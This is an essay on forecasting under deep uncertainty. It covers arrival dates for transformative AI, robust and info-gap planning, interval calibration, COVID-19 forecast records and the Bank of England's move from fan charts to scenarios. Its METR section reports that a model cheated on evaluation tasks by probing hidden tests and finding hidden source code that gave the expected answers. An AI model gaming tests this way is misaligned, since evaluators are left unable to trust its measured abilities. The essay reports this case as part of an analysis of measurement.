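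Ord warns against two responses to this uncertainty. One is to treat it as permission to believe whichever date is most convenient, which he expects many government ministers to do. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts admit it might not. The other is to wait until the experts know more. Ord thinks they probably won't know much more until the technology is almost here, when only crude responses will be possible. If so, people planning for AI can rely on signposts much less than the Environment Agency can, and have to do more of their preparation in advance.

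Ord recommends a portfolio of projects suited to both early and late arrival of transformative AI. He wants governments and universities to do much more to prepare for early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much influence. Ord gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so he estimates that a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. That estimate is a little high, because a book that becomes influential one year before transformative AI arrives has much less time to do good than one that has twenty years.

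He also points out that the later transformative AI arrives, the more the world will have changed. If it arrives in 2035, there may be different leading companies, a much stronger Chinese chip industry and high unemployment. Plans that depend on today's officials would then be less useful, while some that are politically impossible now might work.

The case for a portfolio depends partly on diminishing returns. Suppose the people in the foundation's example split equally between plans A and B. If half the people achieve half as much as the whole group would, the results are 5 in the early future and 7 in the late one, worse than C in both. But if the first people to work on a problem pick the easiest tasks, half the group might achieve 70% as much as the whole group would. The results are then 7 and 9.8, slightly better than C.

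### Whether early arrival deserves more effort

One reader of Ord's essay accepts that forecasts should be wide but thinks most people should still concentrate on early arrival. The reader sees a 50% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within five years, and argues that work has more effect if that happens because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, measures are easier to design for a world that resembles today's, and the danger is greater, so there is more to gain by reducing it.

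Leverage changes the foundation's sums. If any success in the early future does k times as much good as the table assumes, C remains better than A only while

3kp < 7(1 − p).

At a 20% chance of early arrival, close to Ord's figure for the next five years, C is the better plan unless k is above about 9.3. At 50%, A is better once k exceeds about 2.3. The payoffs are invented, and the critic's and Ord's probabilities aren't directly comparable because they are forecasting somewhat different events. But the calculation shows that two people could agree on the whole table and still choose different plans because they disagree about leverage, which nobody has measured. Ord accepts that work done now has an extra advantage because so few people are doing it, and that this sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late.

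The critic also claims that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. This would raise A's payoff in the late future. If it rose from 2 to 9, A would be at least as good as C in both futures, so the foundation could rule out C. Even without any extra leverage for early work, the foundation would then prefer B to A only if the chance of early arrival were below about 23%. Another reader replied that preparing for early arrival can do harm. AI companies sometimes argue that powerful AI is coming soon anyway, so responsible developers should be at the front, and they then push the technology forward faster. If this reader is right, A's late payoff could be negative.

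Ord's critics disagree about whether people already do too much to prepare for AI arriving early. One says that many researchers working on the wider problems of AI assume there will be time to use their results, and almost never consider what would happen if there weren't.

### Whether good plans depend on the date at all

A campaigner for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI goes further and argues that people spend far too much time on forecasts. The campaigner thinks the danger has clearly been too high and too close for years, and that a plan that has to change with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. Some people have abandoned promising projects that would have had their greatest effect in 2029, then spent months looking for quicker ones that turned out to be worse. They forgot that a project can do some good before it is finished, and that the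 technology may well arrive after the median forecast date.

The last point is a good one, and it follows from taking the whole distribution seriously. But another writer on AI policy replied with a list of decisions that a narrower forecast would change:

- whether to concentrate on persuading the current American administration;
- whether to put effort into public statements that the eventual decision-makers may have forgotten;
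- whether a young researcher should get to work now or go to graduate school first;
- whether philanthropists should spend their money now or save it;
- whether to study the safety of today's models, which may or may not resemble the ones that matter.

Most of these are roughly choices between two plans, with no good third option. For example, someone can't spend the next five years both in graduate school and in a full-time policy job. The writer added that forecasts have helped persuade people in government to take AI seriously, which is useful even if the forecasters' own plans don't depend on the date.

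The campaigner may still be right about a pause. If it is the best policy whether AI is three years away or thirty, its supporters don't need a better forecast. But nobody in this exchange tested that claim the way Kalra and colleagues tested Lima's reservoirs. One supporter of a pause thinks it is clearly the best response if AI arrives early, but is less sure if it arrives late, because some research might then have time to succeed. A plan that works whatever the date can also fail for other reasons. A pause might fail at any date if one leading country refused to join, so a proper test would have to include futures in which all of them join and futures in which one refuses.

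### Probabilities hidden in the choice of futures

An analyst who refuses to assign probabilities still has to decide which futures to run. Kalra and colleagues say their choice of 300 futures was arbitrary and that 250 or 500 might have worked as well. They are probably right, but how an analyst spreads the futures can matter much more than how many there are.

Ord's range runs from 3 to 100 years. If an analyst spaces a large number of arrival dates evenly across it, about 7% of them fall within the next ten years. If she spaces them evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 3 to 6 years gets as many as 30 to 60, about 34% do. If she then recommends the plan that succeeds in the most futures, a plan for early arrival will look almost useless in the first set and fairly strong in the second. By choosing the spacing, she has assigned a probability of 7% or 34% to arrival within ten years, without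 saying so and perhaps without noticing.

A planner must also decide how wide a range of futures to test. The limits for Lima's rivers came from rainfall changes projected by 15 climate models, because nobody had yet made detailed projections for those rivers. The real flows could still fall outside those limits, and testing a plan in 3,000 futures within them instead of 300 would not help if they did.

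One remedy is to bring probabilities back at the end, when people know which ones matter. Follow-up work on the Colorado River found that if the chance of a severe decline in the river's flow was around 30% or more, the measures under consideration would probably not be enough, and the states would need to consider water markets, higher prices or new technologies. Forecasters then only have to agree on whether the chance of a severe decline is above or below about 30%, which is much easier than agreeing on a full distribution for the river's flow.

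### Info-gap theory

Another approach, info-gap theory, starts from a single best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before a plan fails. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed it for cases where people have an estimate but no probabilities. If ũ is the estimate and u the true value, the robustness of a plan is

max {α : the plan meets its goal for every u within α of ũ}.

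The plan with the largest α is the most robust. Finding α is much like working out how much extra load a bridge can take.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, info-gap theory's most persistent critic, objects that it searches outwards from the best estimate and stops at the first failure. Suppose the best estimate for the arrival of some technology is 2035. Plan X succeeds if it arrives between 2029 and 2041, and plan Y succeeds if it arrives in 2031 or later. The estimate can be wrong by six years in either direction before X fails, but by only four before Y does, so info-gap theory ranks X first, even though Y would also succeed at any date after 2041. If the estimate moves to 2040, X can tolerate an error of only one year and Y an error of nine, so the ranking reverses.

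Defenders reply that the theory sets no upper limit on α, so an analyst can consider errors of any size. That is true, but the theory still ranks each plan by the smallest error that would make it fail, and what happens at larger errors doesn't affect the ranking. This is reasonable for a bridge whose normal load engineers know well, but much less so for the arrival of transformative AI, where Ord's 80% interval is almost a century wide and the central estimate is among the things people disagree about most.

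## Whether the stated width can be trusted

Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI is 97 years wide, but even a range that wide can be too narrow. All four views of uncertain projections depend on whether such ranges reflect what people know. A town can rely on a flood range of 5 to 12 metres only if floods seldom fall outside ranges like it.

### How to check an interval

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 90% interval is the right width, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will miss about one time in ten. Checking the width requires collecting many forecasts from the same person or model and calculating the fraction of intervals that contained the true value, which *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) calls the coverage rate.

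Checking whether a forecaster's intervals are well calibrated takes a large number of questions. Suppose her 90% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time. She has a 15% chance of getting nine or more right out of ten unrelated questions, and so looking well calibrated, but almost no chance of getting at least 85 right out of a hundred.

Coverage is also easy to fake. A forecaster could give a range of zero to a trillion for nine questions out of ten and an absurdly narrow range for the last. Her coverage would be 90%, and her forecasts would be worthless. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain a measure that prevents this, the interval score:

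score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth falls outside the range).

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range, and α is the probability it leaves out, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. At that level, each unit of width adds one point to the score, and each unit by which the range misses the true value adds 20. Lower scores are better. If the true value is 50, a range of 0 to 100 scores 100, a range of 40 to 45 scores 5 + 20 × 5, or 105, and a range of 40 to 60 scores 20.

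With a penalty of 20, a forecaster expects the best score when she reports the interval she believes. Raising the top of her range by one unit adds a point for certain and saves 20 points if the truth lies higher still, so it is worth doing as long as she thinks the chance of a higher value is more than 1 in 20. She should stop when she thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is above the range. The same reasoning puts a 5% chance below the range, which leaves her 90% interval.

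Other scores that reward honest forecasting can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare a wide forecast with an average of 60 and a narrower one with an average of 80, for a count that turns out to be 190. A score based only on the probability given to 190 favours the wide forecast. A weighted average of interval scores favours the narrow one, because its percentiles were generally closer to 190. If the count were hospital beds needed, a manager who prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under the wide forecast and 128 under the narrow one, so the narrow forecast would have left her with a smaller shortage.

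### How often people's ranges contain the truth

People who give ranges from their own judgement usually make them much too narrow. In an experiment published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. About 20 of 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Don Moore and Paul Healy, reviewing later research in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), report that people's 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half the time.

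Professionals have also given ranges that were too narrow in their own field, which may be a fairer test than trivia questions, since few people have practised giving ranges for trivia. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from American finance executives over ten years. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. That gap is large, but the evidence is weaker than 13,300 separate tests would be, because all the executives in a given survey were forecasting the same market, and one crash could make many of them wrong at once.

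### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Models can also give intervals that are too narrow. During the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from universities, companies and individuals. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared forecasts from 28 models with the deaths that states later reported. The evaluation covered 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021, and forecasts one to four weeks ahead. The 28 models include an ensemble, which combined the forecasts of all eligible models, and a baseline, which used the latest week's deaths as its central forecast.

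None of the 28 sets of 95% intervals contained the truth 95% of the time in the 50 states. The median coverage was 79%, and three models had coverage below 35%. The table gives some examples. Error is the weighted interval score relative to the baseline, so lower is better.

| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
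| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 91% | 70% | 0.83 |
| Baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 52% | 22% | 0.75 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |

The baseline had better coverage than most of the models, but most of them had a lower error. USC-SI_kJalpha's error was well below the baseline's, even though its 95% intervals missed the true value nearly half the time, because its central forecasts were much closer to the truth. An official who wanted only a best guess might reasonably have used it, but she should not have treated the top of its range as a bad case to prepare for. DeepGLEAM's intervals were too wide in the middle of the distribution and slightly too narrow at the edges, so multiplying every width by the same number would not have fixed them.

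The ensemble's intervals were also less reliable at some times than their average coverage suggests. The models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In waves in North Dakota and Florida, less than 80% of the outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals. In Louisiana and Michigan at least 95% did, but the intervals were very wide. Hospitals most need a reliable upper limit when deaths are rising quickly, and the average is a poor guide at those times because it comes mostly from calmer weeks.

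Some of the misses probably came from treating projections as forecasts. The Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but Cramer and colleagues say that most models assumed a particular course for both.

### Climate sensitivity

The climate's sensitivity to a doubling of carbon dioxide has one true value, so nobody can compute a coverage rate for it. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5–4.5°C. In 2013, after 34 years of research and great improvements in computers, the IPCC gave the same range, with a probability of at least 66%. In 2021 it narrowed the 66% range to 2.5–4°C and gave a 90% range of 2–5°C.

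The IPCC narrowed its range by combining evidence about how clouds and other parts of the climate respond to warming, how much the world has warmed since the nineteenth century, and how much it cooled and warmed in the distant past. The range from the newest generation of models, about 1.8 to 5.6°C, was wider than before. A very low sensitivity is hard to reconcile with what scientists have learned about clouds, and a very high one is hard to reconcile with the temperatures of the ice ages.

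Combining evidence helps most when the errors are unrelated. If three estimates are equally uncertain and have independent errors, the uncertainty of their average is 1/√3, or 58%, of the uncertainty of each one alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 82%. Three runs of similar climate models may therefore reduce uncertainty less than one model combined with one set of measurements from ancient ice.

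The 66% ranges that the IPCC later published lie inside the 1979 panel's range, which is some evidence that the panel was not overconfident. But this is only one case, and the panel didn't attach a probability to its range, so it gives little reason to trust other experts' 90% intervals.

### AI forecasts that have resolved

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, about threats to humanity and related trends. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that on four questions about AI, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International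 Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The four surprises have much the same cause, so they are weaker evidence of bad calibration than four independent errors would be. Language models improved faster than most people expected, and anyone who missed that was likely to be wrong on all four. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. So a reader can't correct these forecasts by assuming that the forecasters always underestimate progress.

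Later results for AI are similar. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a late 2025 survey in which experts forecast the best score on a set of very hard programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One reader pointed out that this was 5 of 15 problems, so each additional solution raised the score by almost 7 points.

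The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs for the task. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours. With more than seven months left in the year, both medians looked likely to be too low, but the intervals around them could still contain the true value.

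An exercise that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 tested the ranges more directly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), actual scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell far into the upper tails of the forecasters' distributions. By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

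Other forecasters have done better on AI. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 421 people answered a survey described in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. On one benchmark they expected 88% and the actual score was 81%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says the respondents came mostly from AI Digest's newsletter and X posts and had fairly short timelines. They were forecasting only a year ahead, which is easier than three, and they already expected rapid progress. The record so far doesn't show which advantage mattered more.

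### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A decision about how to score the data can also make a range too narrow. METR measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a skilled human takes to do software tasks that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same test setup. In some tasks the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests, and in another it found hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

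METR (2026) tried three ways of dealing with the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the widest interval is 11,400 hours, nearly six years of full-time work. The interval is so wide partly because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model. But the range of 5 to 40 hours is more likely to mislead. It contains neither of the other two estimates, even though it spans a factor of eight and so looks suitably cautious. A reader who saw only that row would not know that a different scoring rule could multiply the result by more than 20.

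None of the three rules is obviously correct. A model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability, and counting it as success may overstate it. METR said none of the figures was a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared. This evidence may be good, but it comes from outside the interval.

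### Error from outside the model

Even a modeller who tries every scoring rule she can think of may have made a mistake she doesn't know about. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from within, so he could not have accounted for it in his range.

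Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters for small risks. If X is a disaster and A means that the argument about its probability is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A risk report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is

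0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Roughly ten of those eleven come from the possibility that the model is wrong, so refining its inputs would hardly change the answer.

Estimating a 1% chance of a serious mistake is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most were slips in rounding or copying. They also describe the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. Its designers were experts in a mature science who knew how dangerous a mistake would be. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

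The chance of disaster if the model is wrong is much harder to estimate, and it largely determines the result. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what number to use. If the fallback risk in the example were one in 100,000 instead of one in a thousand, the overall risk would be about 1.1 in a million, hardly more than the model's own figure. Someone who wants to stop a project can therefore always propose a high fallback risk. Ord and colleagues partly answer this worry. They argue that nobody can name a way for something like dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. But people will still disagree about the number when there is a conceivable mechanism.

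The same formula applies to intervals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the wrong form, and that when it does, its intervals contain the truth only 30% of the time. Its 90% intervals then contain the truth 84% of the time overall, which many users could accept. Its 99.9% intervals contain the truth only 93% of the time, so they miss about 70 times as often as the stated one in a thousand.

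So unknown errors matter less to people who use only the middle of a distribution than to people who depend on its tails. Suppose the model behind the town's flood range gives a 1% chance that the highest flood will stay below 4 metres. If there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, and a 50% chance of a flood below 4 metres if it is, the overall chance rises to about 6%. The town should probably still raise the wall. But an engineer who has to keep the risk of failure below one in a million can't ignore a 10% chance that her model is wrong.

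### What people can check before a forecast resolves

The Bank of England publishes its inflation forecasts as fan charts and soon learns how each one turned out, but someone who forecasts the climate of 2100 or the arrival of transformative AI may wait decades. In the meantime, others can check whether the same method works on nearer or smaller events. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a model of rare disasters on the smaller, more common disasters that it also predicts. If the town's model implies a 3-metre flood every five years but the town has recorded one only every twenty, the model's figure for the highest flood deserves little trust.

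*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular contests on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. These would reveal forecasters who are badly wrong about the near future, but good results may not show that a forecaster is right about the distant future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute thinks the rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Trends have much more time to change over several decades.

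Two teams in the Forecast Hub forecast deaths up to 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states. Their average error was 2.9 to 4 times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. Their intervals widened, but most of the increase in error came from penalties for forecasting too few deaths, because the teams had not allowed enough for new waves.

A modeller can also hold back some past data and test the range against it. The gardener with 100 summers of rainfall records could calculate a 90% range from the first 70 and see whether about 27 of the remaining 30 fall inside. If rainfall has been rising, many of the later summers will fall above the range, and she will learn that her model has the wrong form. The test is less convincing if she tries twenty models and keeps the one that does best on those 30 summers, because she has then used them to build the model. It can also make her model look better than it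 is if she uses figures that officials corrected years later, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The test also only covers conditions like those in the records, which do not include 6°C of warming.

Comparing models can reveal mistakes that no past data would expose, provided the models are really different. Suppose a second model, also with a 1% chance of being wrong, gives the same one-in-a-million figure for the risk discussed earlier. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the overall risk falls from about 11 in a million to 1.1. If each model shares half its flaws with the other, the risk falls only to about 6 in a million. The EA Forum's *Model uncertainty* warns that combining several models may not be enough, because all of them may be inappropriate. Anyone who wants to count a second model as confirmation should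 first find out whether its makers used the same data, copied the same code or left out the same process, as everyone who modelled nuclear war before 1982 left out the smoke.

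## How to present a very uncertain projection

An interval can have the right width and still mislead readers. The engineers at the leaking chemical dump could honestly describe their projection in at least seven ways, and an official deciding whether to pay $20 million for a seal would learn something different from each.

| Format | Example | What the reader learns | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
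| Single number | "10 million dollars" | A figure to compare with the price | That the damage could easily be several times larger or smaller |
| Range | "90% interval: 1 to 100 million" | How far out the central figure could be | The chance of passing any particular value, such as the price |
| Full distribution | A curve, or a list such as "31% above 20 million, 5% above 100 million" | The chance of passing any value | Simplicity, and any sign of which parts of the curve rest on data |
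| Fan chart | Bands showing total damage in each future year | How the uncertainty grows with time | The causes of high or low damage, and everything outside the outer band |
| Scenarios | "A slow leak costs 3 million, a burst 150 million" | What might happen, and why | How likely each one is |
| Verbal probability | "Serious damage is unlikely" | A quick impression | The number, because readers supply different ones |
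| No probability | "We cannot say how likely a burst is" | That the experts have no good basis for a number | Any way to weigh a burst against the price |

Giving the official a single number is risky because the seal's price lies between the engineers' median and their mean, so her choice may depend on which one she sees. Adding the range doesn't help her much, since the $20 million price is well inside it. The full distribution does help, but its curve looks as precise at $1 billion, where the engineers have no data, as it does at $10 million.

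### How people read ranges

Officials sometimes leave out the range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the statement was in words instead of numbers. So "between 1 and 100 million" is probably safer than "considerable uncertainty remains". But these were estimates of existing facts, and people may be less forgiving of a forecast that spans several decades.

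Ranges and probabilities can also improve decisions. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company, who must pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if they freeze. In a hypothetical case where salting costs a sixth of the penalty, the manager should salt whenever the chance of ice is above about 17%. She can't tell from a forecast low of 1°C whether that chance is 10% or 40%.

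Across three experiments, participants who saw uncertainty estimates along with the temperature made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only the temperature. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only the temperature grew reluctant to act, and the uncertainty estimates reduced this effect. Joslyn and LeClerc later found that such estimates also increased trust in climate projections. But the road managers could learn from a series of nights, whereas a city decides only once whether to seal its dump.

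People prefer narrow ranges before an event but judge wide ones more favorably once they know the outcome. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals may be more likely but are perceived to be less certain* (2019), Løhre, Teigen and colleagues describe the preference for narrow ranges, which sound more certain even though wide ones are more likely to be right. In *The boundary effect* (2018), Teigen, Løhre and Hohle showed people forecasts of floods and volcanic eruptions and the outcomes. Participants considered a forecast correct if the outcome fell inside the range or at its edge, and paid little attention to its distance from the most likely value. They considered the same outcome a miss if it fell just outside a narrower range, even when that range was presented as covering only 50% of outcomes and the wide one 90%.

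A forecaster can have a reason to give narrow ranges when seeking funding and wide ones when people are going to check them. The interval score removes both incentives by penalizing ranges for being wide and for missing the outcome, but few ministers will calculate it.

Another option is to draw several models' forecasts on one chart, so that readers can see that they differ. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations* (2023), Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues tested this with forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in three studies with 1,299 participants. Trust rose with the number of forecasts shown, then levelled off at about six to nine. Participants trusted simpler charts most, including one with a single 95% interval, but that chart was also the most likely to lead them to predict the wrong trend. They also highly trusted intervals labelled 50% or even 25%, which suggests that many readers assume the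 truth lies inside a shaded band, whatever its label.

These results support putting numbers on uncertainty, but they also suggest stating the chance that the outcome will fall outside the range. "There is a 1 in 20 chance that the damage will exceed 100 million dollars" is harder to misread than a shaded band on a chart.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has published fan charts for inflation since 1996. Its Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to keep inflation at 2%, and it has to look ahead because a change in rates has most of its effect over the following year or two. In the current version of the chart, inflation should fall within the darkest band 30 times out of 100 and somewhere inside the fan 90 times out of 100.

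For many years the Bank built each fan from halves of two bell curves with the same peak, μ. One half had a standard deviation of σ₁ below the peak and the other had σ₂ above it. The chance of inflation above the peak was then

σ₂ / (σ₁ + σ₂),

and the mean forecast was

μ + √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁).

If the peak is 2%, σ₁ is 1 percentage point and σ₂ is 1.5, there is a 60% chance of inflation above 2% and the mean is 2.4%. The width came mainly from past forecast errors, while the skew came from the committee's judgement about the direction of the risks. Readers could not tell from the finished chart how much of it was based on past errors and how much on judgement.

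Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at its request after several years of large economic shocks. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he recommended that the Bank eliminate its fan charts. His eleventh recommendation, reproduced in Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data*, was based on the charts' "weak" conceptual foundations, the little they convey that the Bank could not say more directly, and the little attention the public pays them. He also wanted the Bank to stop publishing its mean forecasts and to describe the risks in words instead.

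The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of Ben Bernanke's recommendations, and agreed that fan charts had not been an effective way to tell the public about risks. But it has not dropped the charts, and said it would need to give "careful consideration" to whether scenarios could replace them.

Some economists outside the Bank were wary of the change. King's College London's *The Bernanke Review into the Bank of England's forecast process*, a collection of responses, includes former committee member Charles Goodhart's essay "The grass is always greener: farewell fan charts, welcome scenarios".

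The fan charts' record is also better than Bernanke's verdict might suggest. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found that the charts were relatively well calibrated for inflation, though less so for economic growth. Their own method, which estimates percentiles directly from data, did better in some respects, especially in the tails. They share Bernanke's concern about how the charts were built, because the charts blurred past forecast errors with judgement. But that is a reason to build the distribution better, since removing the chart would leave readers with no probabilities.

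### The turn to scenarios

Clare Lombardelli, the Bank's deputy governor for monetary policy, is more concerned about what fan charts leave out. In *Central bank communications and uncertainty* (2025), she says that building everything around one forecast made the committee seem more certain, and more united, than it was. A fan chart shows that inflation may differ from the forecast but doesn't explain how or why. A scenario can describe oil prices staying high, workers demanding larger pay rises and the Bank raising rates in response. She thinks scenarios can reach a wider audience than fan charts and help the committee test a policy before adopting it. She doesn't put much weight on their numbers, and says the main lessons for policymakers will often be "directional and qualitative".

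In spring 2026, a war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. The Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios without calling any of them central. In Scenario A, oil and gas prices followed the path implied by futures markets, and a weak economy kept the shock from spreading to wages and other prices. In Scenario B, energy prices stayed higher for longer and had a small effect on wages and other prices. In Scenario C, oil rose to $130 a barrel, and the effects on wages and other prices were much stronger.

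The table shows what the Bank projected in April and in its next two reports, each for a date about a year ahead.

| Report | Date projected | Central projection | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Second quarter of 2027 | None | A: 2.9%; B: 3.2%; C: 5.6% |
| July 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 | 2.6% | Milder: 2.4%; adverse: 4.1% |
| November 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | 4.0% | Weaker demand: 3.6%; adverse inflation: 5.5% |

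Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, discussed the missing forecast in a June speech, *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He accepts that every projection is partly a what-if. He cites the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which traced much of the Bank's largest inflation forecast error, in late 2022, to energy prices and other global factors that had not followed the assumed paths. But he argues that scenarios can supplement a central forecast but cannot replace it, because nobody can build an upside or downside case without first deciding what it departs from. He adds that if the Bank does not publish a central view, markets and commentators will supply their own. He also defends the fan chart, whose problems he attributes more to poor inputs and execution than to the idea itself. Removing the chart, he points out, does not remove the uncertainty.

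Taylor then worked out the forecast that the Bank would normally have published in April, using the market path for energy prices and the usual judgement about their effects on wages. It fell between scenarios A and B. He also noticed that the three scenarios changed both the energy shock and the response of wages and prices, so readers could not separate their effects. He combined three settings of each and plotted all nine scenarios. In the first year, the results depended mostly on energy prices. The response of wages and prices made more difference in the second and third years, so the Bank would learn little about it from the first year of data.

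The central projection returned in July. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month describes it as a baseline that most of the committee considered reasonable, and adds a milder and an adverse scenario. It also includes fan charts, but the committee no longer uses their skew to express its judgement, and their width reflects only the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic. This partly answers Bernanke's objection about foundations, since the committee's judgement now appears in the scenarios instead of the fan charts. However, readers who look only at the fan charts will miss the report's statement that high inflation is a greater risk than low inflation.

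The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November kept the same arrangement, with scenarios that cover a wider range than July's. Energy prices had risen again, and the central projection for inflation in the second quarter of 2027 was 4.9%, above the 4.5% in July's *adverse* scenario. This does not prove the Bank wrong, because it had said in July that worse outcomes were possible but less likely. But anyone who had treated the July scenarios as the limits of what could happen would have seen the Bank's central projection move outside them within four months.

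### Whether scenarios without probabilities help anyone choose

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital was using the April report to decide whether to fix its energy prices for the following year, at an extra cost of £2 million. If it didn't fix them, it would lose nothing in Scenarios A and B but would pay £10 million more in C. It should fix its prices if the chance of something like C is above 20%. The April report describes C vividly but doesn't say whether its probability is 2% or 40%.

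Taylor says in his speech that energy prices in C were at roughly the 95th percentile of the outcomes implied by options markets, so the chance of prices at least that high was about 5%. That chance adds £0.5 million to the hospital's expected bill. Prices between B and C would also cost the hospital money. If they cost £5 million on average, it should fix its prices only if the chance of prices landing in that range is above 30%. This is a rough calculation, but the hospital can now ask an energy analyst whether the chance is that high.

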